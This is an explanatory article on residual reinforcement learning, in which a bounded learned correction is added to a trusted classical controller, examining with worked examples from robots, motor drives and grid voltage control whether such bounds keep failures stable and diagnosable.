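# Learned corrections on top of classical controllers: does a trusted base keep failures diagnosable?

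## How a learned correction is added to a trusted controller

In residual control, a conventional controller that engineers already trust, called the base controller, keeps running the system, while a learned component, called the residual, adds a correction to its commands. The correction is usually small and limited in size. The largest change the residual may make to a command is called its authority. Engineers have tried residual control on motors, power grids, hydropower plants, buildings, robots, aircraft and engines.

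Engineers add a learned correction partly to improve performance, since it can pick up effects that the base controller's designers could not model. They also hope to limit opacity, meaning the inability of engineers or operators to say why a controller issued a given command. Nobody can read a neural network's weights the way an engineer reads a formula. If the network can only make small changes to the commands of a readable controller, perhaps the unreadable part of the system stays small as well. It is much less obvious whether that still helps after something has gone wrong.

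### Feedback control and its usual forms

A feedback controller steers a physical process, which engineers call the plant, by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. In a heated room, the target temperature is the setpoint, and the gap between the setpoint and the thermometer's reading is the error. The radiator valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant, and the number the controller sends to the valve is the command. Every command changes the temperature, and so changes the measurement on which the next command depends.

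Most controllers in industry are simple. The proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID, adds up three terms:

$$u = K_p\, e + K_i \int e\, dt + K_d\, \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here *u* is the command, *e* is the error, and the three *K*s are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. According to IEEE's *Feedback control*, PID and its simpler variants run over nine in ten of the loops that control industrial processes in factories and utilities. Because the command is the sum of the three terms, an engineer who wants to know why the valve opened at 3 a.m. can look up how much each term contributed.

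Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to find the sequence of commands with the best predicted result over a limited future period, subject to stated constraints. The controller sends only the first command, then takes a new measurement and starts again. This is harder to follow by eye than PID, but an engineer can still inspect the model and the constraints, and rerun the calculation.

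A rule-based controller is a list of if-then statements. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) gives a very short one for swinging a pendulum upright. If the pendulum is within half a radian of vertical, the program applies a simple formula in the pendulum's angle and speed. Otherwise, it pushes as hard as the motor allows in the direction of the swing. A language model wrote this program, which suggests that a controller's readability depends more on its form than on who or what produced it.

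Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. The policy is usually a neural network. It acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a work on engine control units, points out that the method generates its own training data and needs no labelled examples. However, the policy learns by trial and error, much of it bad at the start, on equipment that may be slow, expensive or easy to break.

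### The basic formula

The residual method keeps the conventional controller and adds the learned policy's output to it. With a limit *L* on the correction, the total command is

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + \mathrm{clip}(r,\,-L,\,+L)$$

where *r* is what the network computes and "clip" cuts off anything beyond the limit. Suppose the base controller orders a valve 60 percent open, the network's output is +9 points and *L* is 5 points. The valve goes to 65 percent. The limit can be absolute, the same in every state, or relative, a fraction of the base controller's current command. Some designs add the correction to the setpoint and leave the actuator command to the base controller.

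*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) has about the plainest base controller possible, for a robot arm that inserts parts. It uses only the proportional term:

$$u_{\text{base}} = -k_p\,(x - x^*)$$

Here *x* is the gripper's position and *x\** is the goal, with gains of 1, 1 and 0.3 along the three axes. Without learning, this controller moves the gripper to the goal from 5 centimetres above it in about 10 steps. The network adds whatever else the insertion needs.

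That formula puts no limit on the correction, but later designs often do. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) makes such a limit a design principle. It leaves a competent stabilising controller unchanged and routes all adaptation through a separate channel whose authority the designer restricts.

### Two papers from December 2018

Two groups published the idea independently in the same month. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, worked entirely in simulation. They observed that a fixed base controller and a plant, taken together, make up a new plant, and that the residual is just an ordinary policy for it. In symbols, if *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* takes the plant from state *s* to state *s′*, the residual faces

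$$T^{(\pi)}(s,a,s') = T(s,\ \pi(s)+a,\ s')$$

where π is the base controller. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the residual, and nobody needs to differentiate the base controller or even know how it works inside. Silver and colleagues also set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so that the combined controller begins as an exact copy of the base.

They tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks. In one, a robot had to drag a block with a hook, using noisy readings of the hook's and block's positions. The hand-designed controller succeeded about 15 percent of the time, and the combined controller reached roughly 80 percent. Learning from scratch made no progress. In another task, pushing a block more slippery than the base controller was tuned for, success rose from about 45 percent to essentially 100. Early in training, performance often fell below that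 of the base controller alone before recovering.

Silver and colleagues describe two roles for the residual. When the base controller is nearly perfect, the residual corrects it. When the base is poor, its outputs are only "hints" that guide exploration, and the network produces most of the behavior. Their residual ranges over the whole action space, so the formula allows it to cancel the base controller entirely. It is hard to see how trusting the base would help in the second case.

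Johannink, Bahl and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot arm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018). The arm had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without tipping them over. The base controller moved the gripper to the gap using only the robot's state. The residual also received the positions and angles of the standing blocks, estimated by a camera system, and earned reward for keeping them upright and in place.

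When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-designed controller and the combined one each succeeded in all 20 trials. The team then randomly left each block straight or tilted it 20 degrees one way or the other. The hand-designed controller now succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the combined one in 15. Training took about 8,000 samples, or about three hours on the real robot, and the network learned to nudge the tilted blocks into line. A person judged each trial by whether the blocks stayed upright and ended in the right position, which doesn't show why the combined controller failed in five trials.

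Two details of the experiment matter for diagnosis. First, Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed base controller makes the robot's tracking error die away exponentially "if the learned controller is neglected". This stability guarantee therefore covers only the system without the correction, but the robot ran with the correction added. Second, the team added a constant bias to the commands. The learned correction came to cancel it, and in simulation performance held steady as the bias grew, while the hand-designed controller got steadily worse. The paper suggests that the same ability could deal with sensor drift in factories. It probably could, but a maintenance crew would also want to know that a sensor was drifting. Compensation that keeps outputs normal while a fault grows unseen is called fault masking, and here it is a by-product of the method working as intended.

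Silver and colleagues kept the base controller to get better performance from less data. Johannink and colleagues wanted the same on real hardware, where random exploration is also a safety concern. Neither paper gave readability as a reason. More recent work mostly repeats these motives. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), for example, lists sample-efficient training and safety during exploration. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* does make a claim about understanding, calling the training process "safer and more explainable" because exploration stays near a proven controller. That claim is about training, though, and how near exploration stays depends on the size of the correction.

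The base controller has also been changing. *Res-HIL* (2026) surveys robotics work in which the base is a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations and a second network corrects it. Some of this work also bounds the correction, but because the base is opaque too, the bound no longer confines opacity to the correction. The argument that a readable base keeps failures diagnosable therefore applies only where the base is a conventional controller.

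### What a bound can mean

When someone describes a residual as bounded, they might be claiming any of these:

1. The limit bounds the command. The actuator never receives more than *L* above or below what the base controller ordered.
2. The limit bounds the plant's behaviour. Temperatures, voltages or positions stay within some known distance of where the base controller would have kept them.
3. The limit bounds the effort of explaining a failure. An investigator has less to work through than if a network had run the whole plant.

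These are separate claims, and any given system, from a motor drive to an aircraft, needs checking against each of them.

The claim about the command is true by construction, as long as the programmers implemented the clipping correctly. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), which studies walking robots that suffer faults, caps the features, gain and weights of the correction, so the architecture itself limits how much the correction can change the command. But the paper calls guarantees of global convergence or optimality under unknown faults intractable.

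Getting from the command to the plant's behaviour takes a model of the plant. The proportional controller above shows how it goes when everything is favourable. Assume that the arm moves in each step by exactly the amount commanded. Write *e* for the error in one direction and *k* for the gain there, and the error evolves as

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + r_t, \qquad |r_t| \le L$$

For any gain *k* above 0 and up to 1, the first term shrinks the old error at every step, while the correction can add at most *L*. The error therefore settles within *L*/*k* of zero, whatever the network computes. The correction can hold the arm off target by at most *L* in the two directions with a gain of 1, and by at most about 3.3 times *L* in the direction with a gain of 0.3. This difference comes entirely from the base controller, because the limit on the command is the same in every direction.

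A formula like *L*/*k* doesn't describe what happens once the standing blocks are included, because a block either topples or stays upright. Johannink's experiment worked because small corrections had large effects, enough to raise the number of successes from 2 to 15. Presumably a correction of the same size in the wrong direction could knock a block over. Keeping the correction small therefore gives little protection where a small change can push the plant past a tipping point.

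The claim about explanation is the least tested of the three and has no natural unit of measurement. The total command at any instant splits exactly into a base part and a learned part, but feedback prevents such a split over time, because the base controller responds to a state that earlier corrections helped to produce. A log might show that 95 percent of the command that caused the failure came from the base controller, even though a hundred small corrections had pushed the plant into a condition that the base would never have reached alone. Conversely, a large correction at the moment of failure might have been a reasonable response to a bad base command.

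A limit does help an investigator where a bound on behaviour holds, because the bound can rule out the correction as the sole cause of a failure. If the arm in the example settled ten times *L* away from its target, the correction alone cannot be the cause, and the engineer can look for a slipped joint or a bad sensor without examining the network. This works only for large deviations, and only if someone has established the bound for the plant as it was when it failed.

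### What diagnosis requires, and how much time there is

Diagnosability is the ability to find, from records and tests, which component caused a failure and how. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list a similar requirement among nine obstacles to using learned policies outside the laboratory. They write that the people who own and operate a system need insight into its failure cases and must be able to trace an error's origins afterwards. Bosio and Mueller also consider finding out which building block led to a failure fundamental in safety-critical settings, and say that this is impossible with neural networks.

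That last statement seems too strong for residual controllers, because locating a fault in a component is a different task from explaining what happened inside it. An engineer with good records and a decent simulator can rerun the incident with the residual set to zero and see whether the failure still occurs, without understanding the network. Explaining why the network produced +5 at that moment remains hard, and adding a base controller doesn't make it easier.

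Even locating the fault depends on what the system recorded. An investigator needs the measurements, the base command, the network's raw output, the output after clipping, and the command that reached the actuator. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes a robot design with a bounded correction followed by a fixed constraint layer. It requires the training records to keep the learned policy's original choice, rather than relabel a clipped command as that choice. The rule is meant to support learning, but it would also help an accident investigator. Chosen and executed commands can differ greatly. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* reports that in an earlier design the activation of a safety shield reached about 70 percent on arms with many joints. A log of only the final commands would omit much of that network's original output.

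All of this assumes that the investigator has time. For infrastructure, the classic reason to doubt this is normal accident theory. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow applies the theory to systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee (complexity) and in which a disturbance spreads before anyone can isolate it (tight coupling). In such systems, small failures can combine, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 came from four failures, each of which the staff could have handled easily on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Nobody saw what was going on until someone new arrived about two hours in. Extracts from Perrow's book in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) describe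 such interactions as "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", even though patient reconstruction later finds mostly banal causes.

Perrow's theory is older than learned controllers, so applying it to them is an inference, though a small one. He lists feedback loops, multiple interacting controls, indirect information and limited understanding among the marks of a complex system, and a residual adds some of each. Uptime Institute's *Solving complex systems failure* (2023) describes operators of highly automated data centres who can often no longer check by eye that an action has taken place, and who depend on indicators that may mislead them. However, Perrow regards a dam as tightly coupled but linear, so a failure there is comprehensible even when nobody can stop it. He also considers ordinary component failures far more common than system accidents. Proponents of a rival theory,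 high reliability theory, have more faith in training and in learning from experience.

An operator who has no time to diagnose a failure can fall back to the base controller by switching off the residual. But Johannink's bias test shows that if the residual has been cancelling a fault unnoticed, switching it off brings the whole fault back at once, in the middle of the disturbance, under a base controller that was not tuned for it.

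## Motor drives: when a limit on the correction keeps the loop stable

In the block-lowering experiment by Johannink and colleagues, the stability guarantee covered only the base controller running alone. Whether a loop stays stable with the correction added depends on how large the correction is and how strongly the base controller counteracts it. Staessens, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur studied this question for electric motors in *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021). They observe that engineers tune industrial motion controllers to be robust across many conditions, which makes the controllers suboptimal in any particular one. A residual could adapt the commands to present conditions, and limiting it should preserve the robustness.

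They tested this on a physical slider-crank, the mechanism that links a piston to a crankshaft, and looked at how the limit affected safety during learning and performance afterwards. They also proved stability for a broad class of mechatronic systems, which combine mechanics, electronics and control.

### Absolute and relative bounds

The experiment compared an absolute bound,

$$|r| \le L$$

with a relative one, in which β is the permitted fraction of the base command:

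$$|r| \le \beta\,|u_{\text{base}}|$$

With β = 0.2, the network can add or subtract up to 10 newton-metres when the base controller commands a torque of 50, up to 1 when it commands 5, and nothing when it commands zero.

Under a relative bound, the total command is always the base command multiplied by a factor between 1 − β and 1 + β. The network in effect raises or lowers the base controller's gain by at most 20 percent, and it can never reverse the direction of a command. This helps an engineer reading a log, because a varying gain is much more familiar than an arbitrary added signal. Control engineers routinely check how much gain change a loop can tolerate, but the usual check assumes a constant gain, and a network may change the gain at every step.

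The relative bound did better in the 2021 work, allowing a larger improvement after training for the same loss of performance during training. Staessens and colleagues attribute this to exploration scaling with the base command, so that the network explores less when the base command is small. However, the network can't correct the base command in states where it is zero but the best command isn't.

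### Treating the correction as a disturbance

Every motor controller has to cope with disturbances such as a change in load. In the stability argument, the residual counts as another disturbance. An untrained network's random output enters the loop at the same point as a natural disturbance of the motor's input, and the base controller responds to both in the same way. If engineers tune the base controller to withstand the natural disturbances plus the worst that the network can add, the loop should stay stable even while the network's output is nonsense.

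The proportional controller of the insertion robot, whose error settles within *L*/*k* of zero, is a simple case of this. A motor controller that halves the speed error *x* at every step behaves in the same way:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.1\,r_t, \qquad |r_t| \le 1$$

Here *k* is 0.5 and the correction adds at most 0.1 to the error per step. If the error starts at 1 and the correction adds the full 0.1 at every step, the error falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and so on, approaching a limit of 0.2.

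The same argument contains a conflict, which Staessens and colleagues acknowledge. A base that rejects disturbances well also rejects useful corrections. For a plant that responds in proportion to its input with gain *P*, under a proportional controller of gain *C*, a constant correction *r* shifts the output by

$$\Delta y = \frac{P}{1+PC}\,r$$

With *P* = 1 and *C* = 9, a correction of 1 shifts the output by 0.1. Raising *C* to 99 reduces the shift to 0.01, so the stronger base cuts both the harm from a bad correction and the benefit of a good one by a factor of ten. It also makes learning harder, because the network can't learn which corrections help if none of them visibly affects the output. As a compromise, the three engineers recommend splitting by frequency, so that the base filters out fast disturbances but lets slow ones have a measurable effect on the output.

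An integral term makes the conflict worse because it keeps adjusting the base command until the error is gone. Suppose a motor runs on target with a command of 20, and the network starts adding a constant 3. The integral term lowers the base command to 17, and the total returns to 20. An engineer who sees only the base command might look for a lighter load or a drifting sensor. The base controller is still as readable as before, but engineers also need the residual's log to interpret its command correctly.

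It is unclear how far the argument extends. The frequency analysis assumes a linear system, and its originators expect the principles to carry over only where nonlinearity is limited. They also call the principles far from practical, and say it is hard to develop bounds that guarantee stability in every application. *TAM* (2026), which adds a learned torque beneath a robot arm's low-level controller, has a similar restriction. Its proof that tracking errors stay bounded requires the base controller to supply the torque predicted by a model of the arm and to damp a particular combination of position and velocity errors. A generic proportional-derivative controller (PID without the integral term) may not meet that condition, even if engineers trust it. *TAM* therefore claims no general stability guarantee, and adds a check on a real arm, which found no dominant oscillation caused by the correction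 in the motions tested.

### Four corrections in one drivetrain

In 2023 Staessens, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur extended the method to a simulated vehicle drivetrain with two electric motors. Drives like this use cascaded control, in which one controller's output is the target for the next. For example, an outer controller sets a torque target based on the difference between the vehicle's actual and desired speeds, and an inner controller drives the motor to produce that torque. In the simulation, the method corrected four such base controller outputs, each with a relative bound of 0.2.

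A correction at an outer level is a setpoint residual, because it changes the target that the next controller tracks. This makes learning harder when separate networks correct each level and learn at the same time, because each network's plant keeps changing as the others learn. A single network with an output for each level solved this problem. During training, it included copies of the base controllers as fixed layers to calculate how a correction at one level would alter the base command at the next.

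The team trained on five and a half hours of simulated driving and tested on another hour, with 20 independent runs for each design. They measured the average gap between actual and desired vehicle speed and compared it with the gap under the base controllers alone.

| How the team trained the corrections | Average reduction in speed error |
|---|---|
| One network that includes the cascade | 14.7% |
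| The same network, with its shared layers learning only from the top level | 11.3% |
| Separate networks, trained one after another | 10.9% |
| One network without the cascade | 1.1% |
| Separate networks, trained at the same time | 0.5% |

All five designs had the same bound. The two near the bottom did badly because several of their runs never found a useful policy. The bound kept performance losses during training small, but it did not affect whether the network learned something useful. When the team varied the bound for the full design, a looser one let performance improve more by the end of training but also deteriorate more along the way. Designers of voltage control for distribution grids must choose a similar limit, and they do so mostly with performance in mind.

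The team also added heavy measurement noise, and the residual still improved on the base, but by less. The experiments included no failed motor or sensor, so they provide little evidence about edge cases. The team did not try to trace an error back to one of the levels, which would be harder here than with a single correction.

In a cascade, a 20 percent bound on each correction doesn't guarantee that the actuator receives a command within 20 percent of the trusted one. Staessens and colleagues warn that successive levels may amplify a disturbance. Suppose the inner controller is purely proportional with a gain of 1, the target is 100 and the measured value is 95. The inner controller outputs 5. If the outer residual raises the target by its permitted 20 percent, to 120, the inner controller outputs 25, and the inner residual may raise that to 30. Each correction has stayed within its bound,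 but the command is six times what the base controllers would have produced in the same state. Feedback would soon begin to reduce the gap, and a well-damped loop might cope easily.

### When the base has nothing left to give

The disturbance argument assumes that the base can always push back harder. Real actuators have limits, and some plants drift away from the target without control. Suppose that the error grows by 10 percent per step if nobody acts:

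$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + 0.1\,u_t$$

Suppose also that the base controller can command at most 1 in either direction. At that limit it removes 0.1 per step, while the drift adds 0.1*x*. The base controller therefore recovers from any error below 1, but a larger error keeps growing however well the controller is tuned.

If a residual of at most 0.2, a fifth of the base's maximum effort, is added after the limit on the base, it can oppose the base and leave a net effort of 0.8. In that worst case, the system recovers only from errors below 0.8. The trusted controller alone would bring the plant back from a starting error between 0.8 and 1, but the combination can let it run away.

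The order of adding and clipping matters here. Suppose the base controller's formula gives −3*x* before any limit, where *x* is the error. For an error of 0.9, it gives −2.7.

- If the software clips the base command and then adds the residual, the motor receives −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The next error is 0.99 − 0.08 = 0.91, and it keeps growing.
- If the software adds the residual and then clips the total, −2.7 + 0.2 = −2.5 becomes −1. The next error is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and the system recovers.

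The second arrangement works because the base commands much more than the actuator can deliver, so clipping removes the residual's effect. A base that always stays within the actuator's limits doesn't have this protection. Model predictive control often stays within them, since engineers can include the limits in its constraints. It would command exactly −1, and adding 0.2 would give −0.8 whether the clipping came before or after the addition.

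A relative bound makes the problem worse than it appears in normal operation. If the base command is usually about 0.25, then β = 0.2 gives the residual an authority of 0.05. An absolute bound of 0.05 would cut the recoverable range only from 1 to 0.95. But the relative bound grows with the command, reaching 0.2 when the base is at full effort, which cuts the range to 0.8. The residual therefore has the most authority when the base command is largest, which is also when the plant is most likely to be in a state the network has rarely or never seen.

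This arrangement still has an advantage, because a well-trained residual can do the most good when the error is large. If the motor can deliver the extra effort, a helpful correction of 0.2 on top of the base's full effort extends the recoverable range to 1.2. Some designers of walking robots go further and use a gate, a rule that lets the correction in mainly when it detects a fault. But giving the correction more authority in extreme states makes sense only if the network can be trusted there, and the disturbance argument was supposed to work without that trust.

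### A limit that grows with the tracking error

A more careful version sets the limit on the correction according to the base controller's ability to recover. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a six-joint robot arm. The base combines model predictive control with a disturbance observer, which estimates unexpected torques by comparing the arm's measured motion with a model. The observer filters out changes faster than about 1.8 cycles per second, and the residual learns to supply the missing part.

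Their limit comes from a Lyapunov function. This assigns each state a number, somewhat like an energy, that is zero at the target and falls as the system returns to it. Here the number is the predictive controller's own optimal predicted cost, *V*. From one step to the next it obeys

$$\Delta V \le -c\,\|x\|^2 + \gamma\,\|d\|$$

where *x* collects the errors in joint positions and speeds, and *d* is the disturbance that remains after compensation. The constant *c* measures how strongly the base pulls the error in, and γ how strongly a disturbance pushes it out. Since the pull grows with the square of the error, a large error leaves the base with pull to spare. Kim and colleagues let the residual use up the spare part and no more:

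$$\|r\| \le \frac{c}{\gamma}\left(\|x\|^2 - R^2\right)_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the correction vanishes within a chosen radius *R* of the target. Like the relative bound, this bound allows the network its largest corrections when the system is performing badly, but it ties their size to what the base can absorb.

The team estimated *c* = 9.65 and γ = 2.02 from simulation and chose *R* = 0.05. At a typical error of 0.1, the derived formula permits a correction of about 0.04 newton-metres, while the disturbances the residual is meant to cancel are around one newton-metre or more. The paper acknowledges that a limit this tight would make the residual useless. The deployed version multiplies the formula by 3.5 and caps the result at 3.0.

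The guarantee survives this loosening, but the region in which it confines the error becomes larger. The paper gives the new radius as

$$R' = \sqrt{R^2 + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{c}}$$

where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the cap. With the published constants this comes to about 0.79, roughly sixteen times the original 0.05. The proof also sets aside an allowance of *cR*²/γ, about 0.012 newton-metres, for the disturbance that the observer misses. When the real one exceeds this allowance, Kim and colleagues note, the size of whatever remains uncancelled determines where the error settles. Good tracking then depends on the network being right, which no bound can ensure.

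The constants are estimates, too. The team set *c* to the 10th percentile of the values in their simulated runs, so the base pulled more weakly than assumed in the proof in about one in ten sampled steps. They also assume that the inequality holds in some region of states, but they don't compute that region. In the earlier example of the drifting plant, once the base is at full effort, the net pull shrinks as the error grows, so a limit that expands with the error would be largest just as the base was about to lose control of the plant.

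Kim and colleagues tested the filter by replacing the trained network with an adversarial one that always pushed as hard as allowed in the same direction as the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical limit with the filter, but grew far beyond that of the base controller alone without it. On a real arm with an added 500-gram mass and oscillating disturbances, the trained residual reduced the average tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres on a circular path and from 27.8 to 23.1 on a figure of eight, over ten trials each. When the team shook the arm's base, a disturbance absent from training, the error fell by 38 percent.

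One of their side findings bears directly on fault masking. They wanted a second network to recognise what kind of disturbance was acting on the arm, and first considered training it to predict the next observation. This failed, they explain, because the better the controller and observer cancel a disturbance, the less it affects the arm's next state. Training the network on the true disturbances, which a simulator can supply as labels, worked. It could then tell heavy payloads from light ones and high friction from low, using one second of history that included past commands and the observer's output. Effective compensation therefore hides a fault from anyone who watches only the arm's motion, but the record of commands and observer output may still reveal it.

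### A shield that was active 71 percent of the time

Another way to protect the loop is to check each command before it reaches the motor. The safety shield in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) does this, and was tested on one simulated arm with seven joints. It was active in 71 percent of steps in a training run that resumed from an earlier one, and in about a third of steps in a run started from scratch.

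In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, the same two researchers repeat the high figure but attribute it to training the policy and the shield as adversaries, not to a structural limitation. The original paper instead describes a problem with restarting the shield's learned function from earlier values. The fresh run suggests that restarting accounts for about half of the shield's activity, though the shield still intervened in a third of all steps without it.

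This is only weak evidence against the claim that the base governs, because the residual was below 1.4 percent of the arm's torque capacity and the conventional controller supplied nearly all of the proposed torque. A count of activations also doesn't distinguish small adjustments from drastic ones.

The shield's interventions are more of a problem. The shield checks whether the proposed torque would make a Lyapunov function fall fast enough, and if not, it substitutes the nearest torque that would, rather than handing control back to the base. In this design, the Lyapunov function is a neural network, and the check also needs a second network to estimate the arm's dynamics. The bound on the residual doesn't apply to the substitution. The size of the change is the amount of the violation divided by a measure of how strongly the motors can affect the function, so the change can be large where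 their effect is weak. The guarantee covers only a set of states in which the researchers calibrated its constants, and they warn that strong disturbances can push the arm outside that set.

On a simpler two-joint arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini found that their full method reduced tracking error by 41 percent under normal friction and 24 percent under severe friction. They found that most of this gain came from the learned Lyapunov function, which was there for safety. A readable base with a residual of 1.4 percent therefore makes the system look less opaque than it is. An investigator could set the residual to zero and measure how often the shield overrides the trusted controller.

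## Voltage control on distribution grids: how large the correction is allowed to be

Distribution grids carry electricity from substations to homes and businesses. Solar panels that feed power back into the grid can push the voltage above its permitted range. The inverters that connect the panels can counteract this with reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and the equipment it serves without doing net work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and injecting it raises the voltage. Reactive power also changes the current in the lines, and therefore how much energy they lose as heat. Volt-var control means choosing each device's reactive power, measured in megavars (MVar), to keep voltages in range and losses low.

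*Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimiser as the base controller and adds a learned correction to its commands. The optimiser uses the current loads and generation to compute the settings that minimise losses while keeping every voltage in range. The calculation requires the impedance (resistance and reactance) of every line, which grid operators rarely know accurately.

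### A base with a wrong model

The team simulated this ignorance on three standard test grids with 33, 69 and 118 buses, the nodes where lines meet loads or generators. It gave the optimiser a model with line impedances 1.5 times the true values on the two smaller grids and 1.3 times on the largest.

In a simplified example, solar power raises the voltage at the end of a line to 1.08 times its nominal value. The upper limit is 1.05, and each megavar absorbed there lowers the voltage by 0.03, so the right command is to absorb 1 MVar. If the optimiser's model has impedances 1.5 times the true values, it predicts a voltage of 1.12 and a drop of 0.045 per megavar, and sets the command to 1.56 MVar. The voltage ends up at about 1.03, which is in range, but the line carries more current than it needs to. The ideal correction is to absorb 0.56 MVar less.

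If the model's impedances were two-thirds of the true ones, the optimiser would order only 0.17 MVar and leave the voltage at about 1.075, well out of range. The simulations covered only impedances that were too high. They also multiplied every line's impedance by the same factor, which is a mild kind of error because the model still ranks the lines correctly by power loss.

How wrong can a model be and still be worth correcting? In a forerunner of the method, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Action Space*, give a condition. If *a*<sub>m</sub> is the command from the wrong model and *a*\* the best command, they require

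$$0 < \|a^* - a_m\| < \|a^*\|$$

This is a weak requirement. If the best command is to absorb 1 MVar, any other base command between 0 and 2 MVar passes. Operators can't check the condition directly, because they would need the accurate model they lack. The team suggests that the model probably qualifies if the combined controller beats both the optimiser and plain reinforcement learning. That is an odd reason to trust the base, because the evidence comes from the network on top of it.

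### Training the correction

At each step the optimiser computes its command. The network reads the power and voltage at every bus, along with the optimiser's command, and outputs a correction. The software adds the two and clips the total to what the device can deliver:

$$a = \mathrm{clip}(a_m + a_r,\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}), \qquad |a_r| \le \delta$$

Here *a*<sub>r</sub> is the correction and δ its authority. The final clip only prevents impossible orders to the device.

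Much as in Silver and colleagues' method, the first corrections are close to zero. The network doesn't learn during the first 960 steps (ten simulated days), and the system performs about as well as the optimiser alone. Performance then fluctuates a little before rising above the optimiser's. The reward penalises losses and voltage violations, so training encourages the network to keep voltages in range but doesn't guarantee this. In 2022 Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't rule out violations in theory, although none occurred in their experiment.

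The team treats each command as independent of the one before, so the network only has to maximise the immediate reward. If this assumption holds, earlier corrections can't have pushed the grid into an unusual state, as they could with a motor or a robot arm. An investigator would therefore need to rerun only the moment when a voltage left its range, without the correction. The investigator could also reconstruct what the device received, because the training data contain the base command and the correction before clipping.

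The 2022 version was harder to interpret in one respect, because it squeezed the network's range to fit the device instead of clipping the final command. If a device can deliver between −2 and +2 MVar, the base command is +1.5 and δ is 1, the permitted corrections run from −1 to +0.5. An output of zero from the network then maps to the midpoint and changes the command by −0.25, whereas with clipping it would mean no correction.

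### The best limit depends on how the network learns

Liu and colleagues measured error as the gap in reward between each method and an optimiser with the true model. They limited the correction to λ times half the device's range and tried ten values of λ from 0.1 to 1. The table compares errors with those of plain reinforcement learning, using λ = 0.5 for the single correction and a further 0.2 for a second one stacked on top.

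| Grid | Error reduction, one correction | Error reduction, two corrections | Best λ, 2024 | Best λ, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 44% | 81% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 69 buses | 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 118 buses | 75% | 78% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 2024 text divides the reduction in error into two parts, each a percentage of plain reinforcement learning's error. Learning on top of a base with λ = 1 reduced the error by 28, 15 and 55 percent on the three grids, and narrowing the limit to 0.5 removed another 16, 34 and 20 percent of that same error, for totals of 44, 49 and 75 percent. The text has errors falling "to" these percentages, but this must be a mistake for "by". The errors were small to begin with, since plain reinforcement learning ended up only slightly worse than the combined controller. Both clearly beat the optimiser with the wrong model.

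If the limit δ is too small, the network can't reach the best command, but setting it too large makes learning harder for two reasons. The software multiplies the network's output, a number between −1 and 1, by δ, so doubling δ doubles the effect of any error in the output. The team also trains a second network to predict the reward for each correction, and its predictions become less accurate as the range of corrections widens.

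The best λ therefore depends as much on the learning method as on the grid. The team used the same grids and model errors in 2022 and 2024, so the optimiser needed the same corrections. Yet the best λ on the 33-bus grid doubled after the team changed the learning algorithm. Some of the difference may be chance, because the team ran each setting only once in 2022.

The two versions also differ on what the base contributes. In the 2022 version, a network that corrected the optimiser without a narrower limit did about as well as plain reinforcement learning, and the team attributed the whole benefit to the smaller range. In the 2024 version, the base helped even at λ = 1.

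### From scale factors to megavars

If the limit is λ times half the device's range, then on a device with a range of −2 to +2 MVar, λ = 0.5 allows the network to add or subtract up to 1 MVar. Liu and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.4 to 0.6, which allows 0.8 to 1.2 MVar on this device, even though 0.3 worked best on their largest grid. However, the paper's method section defines the limit as λ times the full range. Under that formula, λ = 0.5 would allow a correction of up to 2 MVar, enough to cancel any command the optimiser can issue.

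In the earlier example, where each megavar shifts the voltage by 0.03, a full correction of 1 MVar in the wrong direction would take a voltage from 1.03 to 1.06. The 2022 simulations permitted voltages from 0.95 to 1.05. The 118-bus grid has ten devices, and several can err in the same direction at once. An engineer needs the line impedances to turn the limit on commands into a limit on voltages, but the operator doesn't know them. Deliberately high impedance estimates would give a safe limit, but probably a much tighter one than the network needs to perform well.

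The published limit therefore determines how well the network learns, but not how far it could push a voltage. Pumped-storage hydropower engineers have objected that such a limit certifies nothing.

### A second correction on top of the first

Since nobody knows the best limit in advance, the team proposes training in rounds. After the first network is trained, it stays fixed, and a second network learns a smaller correction to the combined command. The team recommends factors of 0.4 to 0.6 for the first network and 0.1 to 0.3 for the second, and two or three rounds should be enough.

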